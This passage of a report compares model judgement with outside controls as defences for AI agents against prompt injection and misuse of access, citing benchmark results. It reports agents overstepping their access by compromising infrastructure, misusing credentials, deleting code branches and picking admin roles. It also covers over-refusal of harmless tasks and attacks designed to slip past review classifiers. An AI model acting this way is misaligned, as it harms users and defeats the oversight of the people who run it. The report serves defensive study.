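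**Testing.** Staff can estimate a model's failure rate by testing it on thousands of requests, but an attacker can write one they didn't test. Rules over a fixed set of actions allow a stronger check. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions, to determine whether a new set of rules would permit any tool call that the old set did not. This check does not establish whether the software enforces the rules correctly or whether the rules match what their writers meant.

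Model judgement and outside controls both block some legitimate tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), a small study, found that a coding agent in a sandbox with no network access completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Every run that failed required an upload, which the sandbox blocked.

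### Five cases at the support desk

| Case | Model judgement | Outside controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a plainly harmful request | Ends the attempt before any tool call | Have nothing to block this time, but still limit the next attempt |
| The model misjudges its setting | Fails, because the action looks acceptable | Block whatever lies outside the permitted systems |
| Text that the model reads redirects it | May catch the instruction or obey it | Limit the loss to one record and approved destinations |
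| The model uses permitted access for a wrong purpose | Is often the main safeguard | Allow the action, because it satisfies the rules |
| An outside control has an unknown flaw | Helps if the model leaves the flaw alone | Fail at that point, though independent controls may hold |

The model's judgement works best against plainly harmful requests, because the model can refuse them even if nobody anticipated them. When the model misjudges its setting, as in Anthropic's three incidents, outside controls help because they don't depend on what the model believes. When an attacker injects an instruction, the model affects how often the attack succeeds, and its permissions affect how much damage each successful attack does.

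If the company's own model finds an unknown flaw, it might leave the flaw alone or report it, but an outsider can choose a model that will exploit it. The company's own model might exploit it too, as OpenAI's agents did with the flaws they found in July. People who expect capable models to defeat containment worry most about models exploiting unknown flaws.

### Permitted access, wrong purpose

The support agent is allowed to read record 4821 and draft a reply to that customer. If the model drafts a reply that pressures the customer to drop a valid complaint, the policy still allows it, because the record, the recipient and the tool are all permitted. Only the judgement of the model, a reviewing model or the employee who checks the draft can stop the reply.

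Agents have misused access they legitimately held. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their message board with a credential meant for downloading packages. In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a code project. Other agents in the log copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these actions to overeager models that took initiative their users did not intend.

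Tests of outside controls show the same weakness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the model, and tests 609 combinations of task and attack by issuing the harmful tool calls directly. Of the 18 attacks that the enforcement layer failed to stop, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. The other four exposed gaps in the policy. Shi and colleagues traced most of Progent's failures on one benchmark to attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. They doubt that a person could have told the two kinds apart without knowing which tools to trust.

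Rules can do some of this work when someone can describe the correct output in advance. In Singh and Srinivasa's study, the agent had to send a status report to an approved service and received an injected instruction to include a secret. When the system checked only the destination, it delivered both the legitimate reports and the secrets. A search for known secret text let every harmless upload through but missed secrets in a different form.

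The researchers then required each report to match an exact template. This blocked both attack runs, but it also rejected two harmless reports over their formatting. A more tolerant template accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks, but it was tested in only four runs. Templates suit status reports but not messages such as a reply to an upset customer.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm. Chu points out that an agent can cause harm by combining authorised actions, none of which would break a rule alone.

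### Evidence for model-side safeguards

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often models compromise infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. It compared the simple prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt from its commercial products, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. With the commercial set-up, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

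A hundredfold reduction from changing the software and instructions around the model would be a large benefit. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the baseline or the number of runs. It says the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average. OpenAI also describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one part of the report and as its coding agent Codex's in another.

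The remaining risk also depends on scale. If the baseline compromise rate were 50%, 1% of that would still mean 50 compromises in 10,000 runs, and OpenAI's tests involved tens of thousands of agents.

OpenAI also ran its reviewing model, auto-review, over records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Because the test was retrospective, it could not show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. Some might have given up, disguised the action or found another route. OpenAI says the safety classifiers it had turned off would also have flagged the work. That is weaker evidence of judgement, because the assigned task was hacking, and a classifier could flag it without recognising that the agents had gone out of scope.

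*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures on auto-review. Routine actions run in a sandbox, and the reviewer decides whether the agent may act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

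On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. It caught 99.3% of injected attempts to run outside code or send data out, and 90.2% when the test also covered deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers sometimes misled the reviewer. The reviewer also cannot see actions inside the sandbox, and a model that hides its purpose could write a request that looks harmless.

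The classifier in Claude Code does a similar job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline matches the fatigue that security staff warn about.

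The classifier has also stopped agents that were about to misuse real access. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, one agent at Anthropic tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An employee asked another agent to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

The classifier does worse on harder tests. The safety organisation Apollo Research designed attacks to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with an older model, Sonnet 4.6, in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions, compared with Anthropic's earlier figure of 17% for overeager actions in real use. The stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, where a small misunderstanding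 of the user's wishes leads to the wrong decision.

### Results for system-level enforcement

Most published tests of outside controls for agents concern prompt injection. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. Researchers plant an attacker's instructions in the tools' output, then measure how often the attack succeeds and how many harmless tasks the agent still completes.

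CaMeL, the design in which an agent writes its plan as a program, divides the work between two models. At the support desk, a planning model would see only the employee's request and the tool descriptions. Its program would fetch the ticket, have a second model with no tools read it and extract the order number, then look up the order and draft a reply. An instruction hidden in the ticket could corrupt the order number but not add a step to the program. Software also tracks where each value came from and can apply a policy before each tool call.

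Progent checks every tool call against rules that a model writes for the task. When the model proposes changing the rules, a solver automatically accepts changes that only narrow the agent's permissions and sends any expansion for approval. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion in their main tests to imitate a careless user.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which a temporary worker agent reads each tool's output. The worker returns a small structured result based on fields the main agent chose beforehand, so the main agent never receives the full text.

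The table shows results on AgentDojo. The task completion figures for Progent's own test come from Singh and Srinivasa. PIGuard is a filter that checks for injected instructions.

| Tested by | Agent's model | Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | 39.9% | 79.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
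| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Progent | 7.2% | 63.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | AGENTSYS | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard | 0.9% | 43.3% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, some much newer, in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent included untrusted text in a message to another, which treated it as an instruction. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

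The loss in completed work was larger. On a different benchmark, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Progent allowed 1.0% of attacks in its designers' test and 7.2% in the test by Wen and colleagues. CaMeL completed 30% of the harmless tasks in the table, but Singh and Srinivasa cite 77% from CaMeL's own paper, where an undefended agent completed 84%. The choice of model probably explains part of the gap, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program before seeing any results. Researchers also tend to know their own design best, and AGENTSYS had the best balance of security and completed work in a test its designers ran.

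Attack rates without defences also differ between tests. Undefended GPT-4o followed 39.9% of attacks in one test, while GPT-5.5 followed none in another, so CaMeL could not lower the rate there. Studies may also count successful attacks differently. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) reports one attack rate for AgentDojo and another for code, and warns that even these two are not interchangeable.

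Two sets of defences can both have an attack success rate of zero for different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences in 50 scenarios. One pair required a recorded confirmation before any high-risk action and checked the action's details against fixed limits. The other instructed the model to ignore outside instructions and filtered keywords. No attack succeeded against either pair, but the agent completed all 20 harmless tasks with the first pair and none with the second.

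With the first pair, the model still proposed the harmful action in about half the attacks, but the software blocked it. The second pair's result depended on how the model behaved. Its attack success rate rose to 1.9% and then 6.2% in two harder tests, though the 6.2% was one attack in 16. The first pair's rate stayed at zero except on AgentDojo, where it failed 0.5% of the time because its rules did not cover password changes.

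A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so low attack success rates on benchmarks are weak evidence that a defence stops such attacks.

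### Whether a robust model is enough

If the newest models resist nearly every injection, the company might reasonably ask why it should pay for outside controls. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against its three models with auto mode on, and only 0.09% succeeded on average without additional safeguards. Training a model once also protects every customer who uses it, while each organisation has to build and maintain its own rules.

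*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the model cannot be the only barrier. It accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls cost money, slow agents down and reduce the amount of work they complete.

Controls outside the model matter partly because users' instructions are often ambiguous. "Deal with this ticket" does not specify which actions the employee has authorised, so the model has to guess, and an attacker can influence the guess. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. These groups were small, but the same pattern generally appeared elsewhere in the benchmark.

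Outside controls also matter because model behaviour varies. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may fail when an attacker changes the input. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's perfect score as immunity, because adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have had some success against every leading model tested. Outside rules can help even when a model is already fairly robust. When Shi and colleagues added Progent to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

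The strength of the objection depends on how much harm a failure could do. If strangers sent the support desk 100 injected tickets a day and the model followed 0.09% of them, it would follow one about every 11 days. The company might accept that risk if the agent could open only one record per ticket, but not if it could open the whole database.

### When rules block legitimate work

The opposite objection is that rigid rules cannot account for purpose, so they block work that a sensible person would allow. The most restrictive design that Wen and colleagues tested, IsolateGPT, prevented every attack but completed only 6% of harmless tasks. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) argues that an overly restrictive defence replaces unsafe actions with failed tasks and invented answers.

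People also work around controls that interrupt them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks for a session or told the tool to stop asking about certain commands. Trębacz and colleagues found internal users who had allowed every command that began with the word "python", which permits almost anything a program can do. A strict rule may protect users less than a looser one if it leads them to remove it.

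But a model's judgement can block just as much harmless work. In Yin's experiment, the instruction to avoid high-risk actions stopped all 20 harmless tasks even without the keyword filter. The confirmation rule stopped none of them, though it relied on someone having recorded each confirmation. A rule can work without taking purpose into account if legitimate exceptions are rare and a person can approve them. It works badly for open-ended tasks, where exceptions are common and nobody can list them in advance.

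### Designs that combine the two

CaMeL and Progent already combine the two approaches by having a model work out what the task requires and ordinary software hold the agent to the resulting plan or policy. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates in the AgentDojo tests widened the agent's permissions, so a person would have had few expansions to review. When people reviewed the initial policies and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to zero.

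These designs can also work alongside a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's check on the data's origin can stop sensitive data from leaving in a plausible email, which a sandbox that permits email cannot do.

Claude Code applies most fixed permission rules before the classifier runs, so the classifier cannot allow an action that those rules forbid. Auto mode ignores user rules broad enough to allow any code to run, because they would let commands skip the classifier's review. For high-stakes production changes, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

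Auto-review can allow an action to run outside the sandbox, so a mistaken approval has effects there. OpenAI's documentation therefore describes auto-review as a complement to good sandbox design, monitoring and an organisation's own policies.

If the support company used this stricter arrangement, its rules would limit the agent to one customer's record and that customer's verified address. A reviewing model would compare each draft with the ticket and hold any that seemed to serve a different purpose.

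The employee who now checks all 200 drafts a day could then study the held ones closely and read the rest more quickly. A reply that pressured a customer to drop a valid complaint still wouldn't break any fixed rule, but it would reach the customer only if the agent's model, the reviewer and the employee all missed it.
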